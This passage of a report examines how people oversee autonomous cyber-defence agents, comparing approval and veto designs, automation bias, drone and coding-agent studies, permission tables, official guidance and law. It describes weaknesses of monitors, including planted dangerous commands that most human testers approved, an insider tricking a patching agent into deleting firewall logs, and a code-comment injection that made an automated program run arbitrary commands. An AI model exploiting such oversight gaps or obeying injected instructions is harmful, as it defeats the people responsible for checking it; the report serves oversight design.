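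On these invented figures, the agent causes more than 30 times as much disruption as the staff. But a five-year trial would have a 59% chance (0.9 to the power of 5) of including no such fault, and in that case the agent would appear twice as safe as the staff.

The result changes if the company installs updates in stages, so that each fault affects at most 20 computers. Five technicians could repair those in an hour, so the average computer would be out of use for 30 minutes and the fault would add only about one computer-hour a year. The agent would then cause about half as much disruption as the staff, even though it would be no better than before at telling an attack from a false alarm.

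## Does human approval or a human veto catch the errors?

Releasing updates in stages limits how far a fault can spread, but it won't stop the isolation agent from picking the wrong computer. A supervisor might catch that mistake if the agent asks for approval and waits. Alternatively, the agent can announce its next action and proceed unless the supervisor vetoes it within a short countdown.

### Requests that nobody looks at

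Suppose the isolation agent proposes 100 isolations and 10 of them are mistakes. The supervisor looks at a random 60 of the 100 in time, recognises half the mistakes among them, and never blocks a correct isolation.

| | Veto during a countdown | Approval before action |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken isolations that go ahead | 7 | 3 |
| Correct isolations that happen at once | 90 | 54 |
| Correct isolations left waiting | 0 | 36 |

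Approval and a veto give the same result for the 60 requests the supervisor looks at, and three mistakes get through. They differ only on the other 40, which go ahead under a veto and wait under approval.

Requiring approval leaves 36 real attacks waiting, which costs £720,000 at the earlier prices. It also holds back four mistaken isolations. If the computers are laptops, that saves £800, so a veto is far better. If they are vital servers, it saves £720,000 and approval and a veto cost the same, because 90% of the proposals are correct and 90% was the threshold for acting at once on a server. If more than one proposal in ten were wrong, approval would be better for the servers.

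Neither human approval nor a human veto stops the three mistakes that the supervisor reviewed and let through. The number of such mistakes depends on how well people check a machine's proposals.

### Four drones and a 30-second veto

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes the experiment that Cummings and Mitchell took their waiting times from, which also tested a veto. Three of the 12 operators used each version of the software, and each operator had four drones and a list of targets for them to destroy.

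| Version | What the software did | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed deadlines and arrival times in a table | The person |
| Passive | Showed the same information as a coloured timeline | The person |
| Active | Also highlighted busy periods and suggested delaying some targets | The person |
| Super active | Showed the timeline and gave up to 30 seconds' notice of each action | The software, unless the person vetoed it |

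Everyone first trained for 90 to 120 minutes. The plan changed 7 times in the quieter half-hour session and 13 times in the busier one, for example when a new target appeared or headquarters removed one from the list.

The veto group had the best overall results, but the evidence for its lead is weak. Its only significant lead in score was over the active group in the busier session (p = 0.032). Its drones also spent the least time waiting for attention, but only the difference from the manual group was significant at the 5% level.

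The detailed results don't support a firm conclusion that the veto version led to more strikes on friendly targets, although the researchers write in their summary that it did. People wrongly destroyed only eight targets in the experiment, and headquarters had already removed all eight from the list. The manual group made the most of these errors. The veto group made more than the passive and active groups, but the differences between the four versions were far from statistically significant (p = 0.878).

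Workload made a clearer difference. Seven of the eight wrong strikes came in the busier session (p = 0.034). Each person had about five chances to make this error across the two sessions, so people avoided it roughly 87% of the time.

The veto group's members often corrected the software without using the veto. They rightly stopped a drone from arming or firing 13 times, but used the veto box for only five of those. The other eight times, they removed the target from the drone's route, which took more steps but fixed the problem before a countdown mattered.

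The operators had an easier check than the example company's supervisor would have. A message with an audible alert had told each operator which target to spare, so the operator had to remember an order rather than judge whether the software's reasoning was sound.

The experiment also did not test approval, in which software proposes an action and carries it out once someone agrees. In the three other versions, people themselves gave the order to fire. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Ruff and colleagues in which a version of approval worked better than manual control or a veto for supervising several drones. Drone research therefore does not clearly show which arrangement works best.

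### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A supervisor with this bias may approve an isolation because the agent proposed it, or miss an attack because no agent raised an alert. Accepting a proposal unchecked is especially easy under a veto, because the action goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it.

Mitchell and colleagues suspected automation bias in the veto group. Its members readily changed the drones' routes, which they saw as their own job, but seemed reluctant to interfere with arming and firing, which they saw as the software's job. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess based on few wrong strikes. The researchers also cite the US Army's Patriot missile system, which often runs in a mode that fires unless someone stops it. During the Iraq war it shot down a British and an American aircraft,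 killing three people.

In the MIT results, the veto group understood the current situation better than any other group, which partly contradicts the concern that people who only watch may lose track of what is happening. Its members had fewer tasks and more time to look at the map. But they were no better at predicting what would happen next, and they answered questions from a simulated commander as slowly as the people who did everything by hand. The researchers think it took mental effort to stay involved in work the software was doing.

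In an MIT master's thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) studied people on missions longer than half an hour in which automated vehicles needed little help. They were distracted most of the time and their attention declined from hour to hour, but their performance didn't always drop. The best performers either concentrated intensely or switched between the mission and other activities in a way that kept them engaged.

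Better agents may make this problem worse. If the example company's agent proposes 20 isolations a day and 1% are wrong, the supervisor sees a mistake every five days on average. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the supervisor sees one every 50 days. The company has far fewer mistakes to catch, but the supervisor gets very little practice at catching them and has good reason to expect the next request to be correct.

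### Is a supervisor worse placed than a driver?

The designers of the Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent doubt that a person can usefully step in. Kott gives the example of a passenger in a self-driving car when a pedestrian suddenly appears in the road. The passenger has been driving less since buying the car and is probably less alert than its collision-avoidance system, so the best choice is usually to leave the system alone. Kott thinks a person has even worse odds in cyber defence, because engineers built cars for human drivers, whereas a network produces too much information, and events on it are over too quickly, for a person to handle.

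Kott offers this as an analogy, without measurements. It fits an agent that has to stop malicious software within seconds, especially in his main case, a vehicle that may have lost contact with its operators. A person who first has to work out what is going on will rarely act that fast.

The analogy fits an ordinary company less well. The example company's supervisor can reconnect a laptop ten minutes after a mistaken isolation, whereas nobody can undo a collision. Many decisions also allow more time than a decision about a pedestrian in the road. Under the earlier assumption about breakout times, half of intruders would take more than 20 minutes to reach a second computer.

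The supervisor may also know something that the agent doesn't, unlike a passenger in a self-driving car, who sees much the same road as the car does. In the false attack on the backup system, the patching record showed that an update had altered the files, but the isolation agent had no access to that record. Someone who knew about the update could have prevented the isolation without being faster or more alert than the agent. But the company could remove this advantage by giving the agent access to the record, which would probably be more reliable than counting on the supervisor to remember the update.

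The supervisor is in one respect worse off than Kott's passenger, who can at least see the pedestrian, because a supervisor mostly sees what the agents and other software report. If those reports are wrong or incomplete, watching the screen more closely won't help.

In Kott's account, people still choose an agent's goals, select the examples it learns from and test its behaviour before it starts work. He also expects an agent to contact a human controller in exceptional cases where safety requires it, and expects outside help to be essential if malicious software defeats the agent. In both cases, a person must still be able to do the agent's job, but will have had little practice if the agent normally does all of it.

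### What cyber experiments have tested

Experiments in network defence could test Kott's claim directly, but most have measured something else. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a game in which people defend a simulated network. In *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games*, Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023) found that people had more difficulty stopping a fast attacker who already knew the network. This is consistent with Kott's view about speed, but the players defended the network alone, with no agent to correct.

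In *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game*, Du, Prebot and Gonzalez also found that human players made similar decisions to an agent that relies on memories of similar situations. A supervisor may find such an agent easy to predict but would also be a weaker check on it, because someone who thinks like the agent is likely to make the same mistakes.

The university's Dynamic Decision Making Laboratory has since tested agents as teammates in human-autonomy cyber defence teams (DDMLab, 2025). Such studies help show how people and agents divide a job. Catching errors is a different task because the person must recognise a bad action and have the power to stop it.

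A NATO exercise in Estonia in 2022 came closer to real operations. In *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, Blakely, Billings and colleagues describe how six teams defended networks with simulated power grids while trying to stop one another from meeting their objectives. Three teams, chosen at random, received a prototype of the agent that Kott describes. Random assignment made the test fairer than letting teams choose, but with three teams on each side, only a very large effect would be distinguishable from ordinary differences in skill. The exercise also compared teams with and without an agent, so it provides little evidence about approval or vetoes.

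*Bounded Reasoning* (2026) tests people and two automated agents on the same task, defending a network of six nodes for 40 rounds against an attacker that learned by trial and error. Some of the people see forecasts of what may happen next. According to the paper, an average over all 40 rounds can hide changes in behaviour. This applies to oversight too, since a supervisor who catches every mistake in the morning and none in the afternoon has the same average as one who catches half of them throughout the day.

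Britain's Ministry of Defence consulted military users in its Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme, which ended in March 2025. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* describes the programme's aim as "Full Auto" cyber defence. Researchers from the company Tulpa interviewed at least ten military stakeholders about what they needed. According to Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025), the programme then had military users evaluate prototypes with different autonomy modes to find out how these modes could build trust and encourage people to adopt the technology.

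Frazer-Nash, the engineering company that led this part of the programme, gives no results in its announcement. Measures of trust and adoption would also be a poor substitute for a count of errors caught, because people can trust an agent that is wrong. The same caution applies to *Adapt and Overcome*, which used written scenarios to survey 103 people about how much freedom an AI teammate should have while a team responds to an attack. The researchers concluded that a team could give the agent more or less freedom at each stage, depending on how formal and predictable the work is. This advice is sensible, but it is based on opinions.

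None of this work measures how often a security analyst accepts an agent's mistake. The closest evidence in this field is Rajhans's small experiment on explanations, in which novices sometimes accepted the AI's written reasons without questioning them.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Much better data exist for programming, where an agent may ask permission dozens of times a day. These data apply to network defence only by analogy, but in both jobs someone has to read a proposed command and decide whether it is safe.

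Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. Users of Anthropic's programming agent were approving 93% of requests at the time. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* took this figure as a sign that human review was not working as a safety control. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

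A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. One checks every request properly and the other rejects 3% at random, so both approve 97%.

| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected | 30 of 30 | about 1 of 30 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 0 | about 29 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

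If only 5 of the 1,000 requests were harmful, the careful user's approval rate would be 99.5%, higher than the careless user's. To find out whether people catch harmful requests, researchers have to know which ones are harmful, and the simplest way to know is to plant some.

Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous command when asked to approve it. Partway through a coding session with each of 1,053 paid testers, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated classifier, a program that judges whether a command is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

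The testers added very little to the classifier, catching only 6 commands that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve a command would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but a person would have had to be asked about every command.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% figure directly to a security operations centre. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A supervisor responsible for a real payroll server would probably be more careful. Anthropic also sells the product and does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same test. That number matters because a classifier that blocked nearly everything would catch most dangerous commands but be unusable.

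Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own settings, and the users who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### Interrupting instead of approving

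Experienced users appear to replace approval with something closer to on-the-loop supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when the company's programming agent still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

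Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, since people who no longer approve each step have to intervene when something goes wrong. Another possibility is that experienced users attempt harder tasks, which give them more reason to interrupt.

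Few of the common reasons for interrupting involved danger. In 32% of cases people wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Like an approval rate, an interruption rate doesn't show how many serious mistakes people failed to interrupt.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped more often than people interrupted it. If an agent can recognise its own uncertainty, the supervisor doesn't have to watch everything. But these questions don't catch mistakes the agent makes confidently, and the isolation agent was not uncertain about the altered files on the backup server.

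### A formality or a safeguard?

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that a reviewer who repeats all of the machine's work removes most of the benefit of using the machine, but one who doesn't may have no basis for approving the result. Under time pressure, review can then become a formality that delays the action without making it safer.

The article gives an example that involves no AI. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems and hired people in the United States, called digital escorts, to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts could refuse a change, but ProPublica reported in 2025 that they were often less skilled than the engineers and did not understand what they were entering, so they lacked the knowledge to recognise a bad one.

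People can slow down a capable agent. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), researchers watched people use an AI assistant to solve security puzzles and gave the same puzzles to four autonomous agents. Agents that directed their own work beat most of the human teams and would have come second overall. But a wrong answer in a puzzle contest harms nobody, so the result doesn't show that a company could safely do without human review.

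People may review well when requests are few, important and explained. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan comes before the work begins and describes the whole job, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. In the MIT experiment, people made only one of the eight wrong strikes in the quieter session. According to the Cipher Brief article, reviewers do sometimes catch errors that the AI is bad at recognising.

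This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people may reject a plan when they prefer a different approach rather than because they found a danger in it. Limiting the number of requests is not enough, since Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. No experiment described here has tested whether a security supervisor catches mistakes planted among rare, important and well-explained requests.

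The case against routine approval is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular replacement. A company should not count on a supervisor to catch mistakes in a long stream of similar requests. A supervisor's review is probably more useful for a plan or an action on a vital server, but the company should test this before relying on it.

### What each design needs

| | Approval before action | Veto during a countdown |
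|---|---|---|
| Time | The action can safely wait until a person has checked it | The countdown is long enough to notice the request, understand it and respond |
| Information | The evidence, recent maintenance and what depends on the computer | The same, plus a signal that reaches a supervisor who is busy elsewhere |
| Authority | Power to refuse, or to choose a milder action | Power to stop the action at once, without asking a manager |

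The main difficulty with a veto is noticing the countdown in time. The drone operators took 264 seconds on average to notice a problem. If the example company's supervisor took as long on average to notice a countdown, and was equally likely to notice it in any given second, they would notice only 11% of countdowns within 30 seconds. Countdowns would have to last about ten minutes for the supervisor to notice 90% of them. An audible alarm should help a great deal, but only if it doesn't also sound for hundreds of routine actions.

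If a check takes 3 minutes, as in the earlier examples, a supervisor who notices an action can't finish checking it within a 30-second veto window. They can catch only mistakes that are obvious at a glance or that they recognize from what they already know, such as a plan to isolate the payroll server on payday. For anything else, the company needs approval, a longer countdown or a quick way to reverse the action.

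Approval allows more time for each request, but the supervisor can still handle only about 14 an hour. If the agents made 100 requests an hour, most would have to wait, or the supervisor would have to stop reading them properly. A checking program could handle the routine requests and pass perhaps ten to the supervisor. Anthropic similarly uses a classifier that reviews each command and returns control to the user after blocking three in a row or twenty in a session, but the company still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

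To catch an error, the supervisor needs information that the agent did not use. If the supervisor sees only the alert that the isolation agent acted on, they will probably reach the same conclusion. For the backup server, the missing information was the patching record.

Authority also includes being able to withhold approval without being blamed for the delay. A supervisor who is blamed for every delayed isolation but never for a mistaken one will learn to approve everything, no matter how good the evidence on the screen is.

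The example company could test whether its reviews work by planting 30 harmless but clearly mistaken requests a month. A supervisor who performed like Anthropic's testers would reject about four of them. Reviewing the planted requests at 3 minutes each would take an hour and a half a month. They would also make mistakes more common, which may help the supervisor stay alert for real ones.

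## Who may decide what in present systems and rules?

Supervisors miss many mistakes in a long stream of requests, so a company has to choose in advance which requests to send them. It can sort an agent's actions by whether staff can undo them, how many machines they affect, how confident the agent is, and how soon they should expire.

### Dividing authority at the example company

The table applies these tests to the example company. The confidence levels for the laptop and the payroll server are based on the earlier cost thresholds, with a margin added for laptops. The other numbers are invented.

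| Action | Can staff undo it? | Limit | Confidence needed to act alone | Who decides | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | Yes, if the company keeps a copy | None, but the supervisor samples 10 a day | 98% that it is harmless | Sorting agent | Never |
| Block an outside address | Yes | 50 an hour | 5% that the attack is real | Isolation agent | After 1 hour |
| Lock an ordinary account | Yes | 20 an hour | 5% | Account agent | After 30 minutes, if the user gives a second proof of identity |
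| Isolate a laptop | Yes, through a protected channel | 20 an hour | 5% | Isolation agent | Never, but a second person takes over after 1 hour |
| Isolate the payroll server | Yes, but not a missed payday | One | 90%, from independent evidence | Supervisor, or the agent above 90% | An unanswered request goes to a second person after 10 minutes |
| Install a patch | Usually | 20 computers, then the rest an hour later | Does not apply | Patching agent, on nights that staff choose | Permission ends at 06:00 |
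| Wipe a computer | No | One per approval | Never alone | Supervisor | Approval ends after 15 minutes |
| Attack an outside computer | Often not | None allowed | Never | Nobody at the company | Does not apply |

The last row partly reflects British law, under which breaking into someone else's computer is generally a crime, even when that computer is attacking you.

The company needs a limit on the total across all agents as well as a limit for each one. Without a total limit, the agents could isolate 20 laptops, lock 20 accounts and restart 20 computers in one hour, which might stop 60 people from working even though no agent had exceeded its own limit.

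A confidence threshold works only if the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the isolation agent reported 95% confidence in 40 alerts about vital servers, and staff later confirmed 24 of them as attacks. The agent would have been right 60% of the time, well below the 90% confidence it needs to act alone. Such alerts are rare, so the company might need years to collect 40. Until then, it should probably require approval for every server isolation.

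Time limits suit blocked addresses, because an attacker can switch to a new address within minutes and the old block soon has little value. They suit isolated laptops less well. If the supervisor forgets a wrongly isolated laptop for 20 hours, the mistake costs £2,000 at £100 an hour. Automatic release after two hours would save £1,800 of that. But it would also release a real intruder, who might reach a second computer and cost the company £40,000. If p is the chance that the attack is real, automatic release is cheaper when:

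(1 − p) × £1,800 > p × £40,000

This holds only when p is below about 4%. The agent isolates laptops only when p is at least 5%, so each one should stay isolated until someone has checked it.

### What official guidance recommends

In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner government agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They recommend classifying an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They say the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

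The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action beforehand. They also recommend checkpoints before actions where an error could do serious damage, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. Someone should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out, because the logs may be the only evidence of what an agent did.

One of their scenarios shows why a company also needs technical limits. A patching agent has permission to change files almost anywhere on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the insider doesn't belong to the group allowed to give such orders. Removing the agent's access to the logs would reliably prevent this, whereas a written rule that it may only install patches would not.

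For the same reason, the agencies advise that agents should never be able to increase their own permissions. When one agent delegates authority to another, the permission should expire and the delegation should be recorded. For a high-impact action, the agent should receive a temporary credential instead of holding a permanent one.

Two of the recommendations need adapting for network defence. The agencies suggest that several agents agree before a moderately risky action, and that a person also approve a high-risk one. But agreement adds little assurance when a single event can mislead several agents, as in the false attack on the backup server.

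The agencies also want agents to stop and ask a person when uncertain. That is a safe default for an agent that pays invoices, since an invoice can usually wait. But a defensive agent that stops may leave an intruder free to continue. The example company's agent could instead block unfamiliar outside connections while it waits for an answer.

The agencies' strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out many defensive jobs, because even an agent that can only isolate computers could halt a business. It would also leave little use for the advice on approving high-impact actions, since agents limited to low-risk tasks would seldom propose them. The agencies may intend the restriction as a starting point, since they also recommend expanding an agent's freedom in stages. Their guidance mainly concerns agents based on language models,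 so it applies less directly to a playbook with fixed rules.

The UK's NCSC, one of the agencies behind the guidance, was more encouraging in its September 2026 post on defensive agents. It warned that defenders can't copy attackers' methods, but said they can still do much to benefit from AI.

### The US Army keeps decisions on risk with people

The US Army is already using agents on its networks. In April 2026 Army Cyber Command, which operates and defends them, set up a small team, Task Force Lexington, to build agents for particular jobs, such as checking individual computers for signs of an intruder. By August it had 17 "agentic mission elements", according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026). Army Cyber Command's commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that people were responsible for all risk and that no agent could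 accept risk on its own behalf.

The agents train for a job to the same standard as people and first practise in a test environment. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that staff then let them work on the Army's network over time, check their work and retrain them. Eubank plans to reduce the restrictions step by step. He said in October that no agent had "strayed", but gave no figures for ordinary mistakes.

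A governance board decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). Eubank says all work has a human in the loop for now. But Ceder also describes daily check-ins between teams of agents and people, which are not the same as approving each action beforehand. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in August Eubank described people as "in and on the loop". That description may be more accurate, since people might approve some actions and only watch others.

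Faster agents are harder to supervise closely. Eubank said that one agent did in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, a daily check-in would cover work that would take a person about three months. A supervisor could discuss the main results but could hardly review every step.

A separate programme, Project Griffin, is meant to act faster. According to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* (2026), the Army wants a system called IRON that can automatically isolate computers or block traffic when signs of an attack pass set thresholds. IRON would also create or update a service ticket for every action, so that staff have a record.

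DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) describes the controls the Army asked for:

- Administrators can set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds that determine how strongly the system responds.
- A "master kill switch" stops pending autonomous actions at the higher response levels within seconds.
- An "undo" function reverses commands that the agents have already issued.
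- Firewall blocks can be temporary.

These controls cover confidence, reversibility and time. The published descriptions don't mention a limit on how many machines the system can affect at once. Such a limit would have reduced the damage from the McAfee and CrowdStrike failures. The kill switch can't stop an action that has already finished. Undoing the action requires the affected computer to receive new commands, and many of the computers that McAfee's update disabled couldn't receive them.

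The Army has not settled how autonomously IRON will operate. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said that agents would respond with a human operator or "perhaps in the future even autonomously", according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* (2026). He acknowledged that this raises policy and legal questions.

Officials are also considering more autonomy in wartime. On 27 April 2026 they asked executives from 14 technology companies how to defend the Army's networks in a fictional 2027 conflict in which an enemy's AI keeps adapting its attacks. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* (2026) reports that Eubank came away wanting a "continuum" of acceptable risk. Pugh suggested that the Army might accept more risk from its agents during a conflict than in peacetime.

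The earlier cost formula supports this only in part. War may increase the loss from waiting but also the loss from a mistake, for example if the agent disconnects a server that soldiers need during an operation. If both rise tenfold, the threshold stays the same. The exercise also can't show that greater autonomy would have worked, because the executives discussed the scenario instead of simulating the attacks in detail.

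Biddle (2026) reports in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* that documents describe an early-stage Army attack programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would find and "neutralize" targets on their own.

### Britain's Cyber Shield

The NCSC and the UK's science and technology department have larger ambitions for defence. On 7 July 2026 the NCSC set out plans for Cyber Shield, which would use "red" agents to look for weaknesses in important networks and "blue" agents to defend them.

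Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense* (2026) lists six things the system needs:

- AI reliable and explainable enough for live networks
- federated agents, which separate organisations control but which can work together
- automatic discovery and repair of weaknesses
- rapid sharing of information about attackers
- national scanning for exposed computers
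- automatic national measures, such as blocking known malicious websites

National scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, according to The Record. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* explains that the agents would first identify weaknesses and threats, and later progress to automatic repair. The NCSC has not set a timetable.

It is also unclear who would have the final say. The Record describes agents controlled by the organisations that own them. But Computer Weekly reports that the agents could run national operations for the UK or work under an individual organisation's authority, within limits set by owners, government bodies or regulators. These arrangements could conflict. If a national agent ordered every hospital to block a website that one hospital needed for test results, someone would have to decide whether that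 hospital could refuse.

A national block also affects far more machines than anything the example company's agents can do. The block is easy to reverse, and blocking a website that people have already confirmed as malicious needs little new judgement. Letting an agent add new websites to the list would be much riskier, because one mistake could cut off many organisations at once. The government could require a person to approve additions, or test each new block on a few networks first.

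Outside experts mostly welcomed the plan but doubted whether organisations could use it. Computer Weekly quotes a director at the security company Illumio who thinks old equipment and slow patching will keep defence from reaching machine speed. He also warned that agents might amplify existing weaknesses if organisations manage identities and data badly. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked what would happen to the weaknesses the system found, since a long list of them is useful only if someone acts on it.

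Michael Jepson of the security company CybaVerse made the more basic objection that many organisations are breached through weak passwords and badly configured systems, not the sophisticated AI attacks that Cyber Shield is meant to counter. This fits the NCSC's finding in November that AI-assisted attackers were using familiar weaknesses. The objection is a reason to fix those weaknesses first, but not to abandon the project, because agents could help find them.

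### The UK government's own trials

A smaller government project shows what agents can already do while people control the results. In weekly sessions over a month, teams from nine government organisations used advanced AI models to look for weaknesses in their published code. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 each, excluding staff time.

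One team used a chain of six agents, each challenging the previous one's work. One agent lowered the severity of a finding after discovering a backup mechanism that reduced the danger. A team member then checked every line, confirmed that the weakness was exposed and dealt with false positives before passing anything on. Other teams gave the models results from conventional scanning tools, or wrote reusable instructions for checking many services.

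Staff fixed all the critical weaknesses. But the 407 findings also include weaknesses that departments already knew about and had protected against. The case study doesn't give the number of new weaknesses or the number of false positives that people had to reject.

One critical weakness let anyone on the internet make an automated program run commands of their choice by posting a specially written comment on a proposed code change. The program's protections against unknown contributors covered the code change but not comments on it. Similarly, a company that requires approval for a powerful action has to make sure there is no way to take that action without approval.

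The teams found that agents reported possible weaknesses much faster than people could check them. The teams reduced the checking work by choosing targets carefully and filtering out doubtful findings. The next phase will extend the work to private code. Since the agents only searched code, the trials provide no evidence about letting them isolate computers during an attack.

The projects' requirements for human approval differ:

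| Project | Stage | Does a person approve actions first? |
|---|---|---|
| Task Force Lexington | In use | Eubank says a human is in the loop for all work, but a board may let agents do some tasks alone |
| Project Griffin | Choosing suppliers | Not necessarily, as the design allows automatic action above set thresholds |
| Cyber Shield | Planned | No general requirement announced, and some functions are meant to run automatically |
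| UK code trials | First phase finished | People checked findings before passing them on, and repairs went through normal procedures |

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure. It probably doesn't cover most network defence. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. The article does not require a person to approve every action.

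The high-risk category includes safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure or to supply electricity, gas, heating or water. Under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, so an agent that only isolates infected laptops would normally fall outside the category. Software that also controls equipment in an electricity substation might fall inside it, because cybersecurity would not be its sole purpose. Recitals are part of the Act's introductory text and help courts interpret the law, but they don't create duties themselves.

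A security tool could also qualify because the Act covers some systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, which might include software that scores employees as possible insider threats. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

Even where Article 14 applies, companies have more time to prepare, because an amendment in force since July postponed most duties for high-risk systems. These duties were due to start in August 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

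Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the best-known US military rule on autonomy, has a similar gap. It requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" when they use autonomous weapons, but the version issued in January 2023 expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. It therefore doesn't govern defensive agents such as IRON or the attacking agents planned under ECHOTRIBBLE.

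*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a wider dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon. A clearer definition would not by itself bring cyber agents under the directive, which would still exclude them. Other laws and military orders still apply to them, including the laws of war during an armed conflict. But commanders and bodies such as Army Cyber Command's governance board largely decide which actions need approval.

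### Who answers for a wrong action?

Regulators can't fine an agent, so responsibility falls on the people and organisations behind it. After the Capita attack, the ICO fined the company, not the analysts on shift or the makers of its monitoring software. Capita responded too slowly, but a wrong automated action could also have legal consequences. UK data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data available as well as confidential, so a hospital whose agent locked doctors out of patient records might have to explain why its safeguards were inadequate.

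The organisation may seek to recover its losses from the supplier, but the contract may limit how much it can claim. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over the 2024 outage, which Delta said cost it about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers had argued that the contract capped its liability at less than $10 million. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed most of Delta's claims to proceed, without deciding who was right. A company that buys a defensive agent should check before an outage how much of the cost the supplier would cover.

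Organisations find it harder to assign responsibility internally when several agents contribute to a mistake. The joint guidance gives the example of agents that approve a payment together, each making part of the decision and keeping part of the record. Investigators may then be unable to tell which agent or design choice caused the error. The agencies recommend that organisations clearly assign responsibility for errors and state in their policies who owns the risk.

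The isolation agent acted one minute after the false alert of an attack on the backup server, so it would make little sense to blame the supervisor for not preventing the isolation. The manager who allowed the agents to work without the patching record should answer for that choice, and the supervisor for what they did after learning of the isolation.

The company could name an owner for every row of its permissions table. The head of finance might share responsibility for the payroll server's row, because they know the harm a missed payday would do. Each owner should be able to change the limits and should review them after a mistake. If nobody is willing to take responsibility for an action that an agent performs alone, the company should require approval for it.
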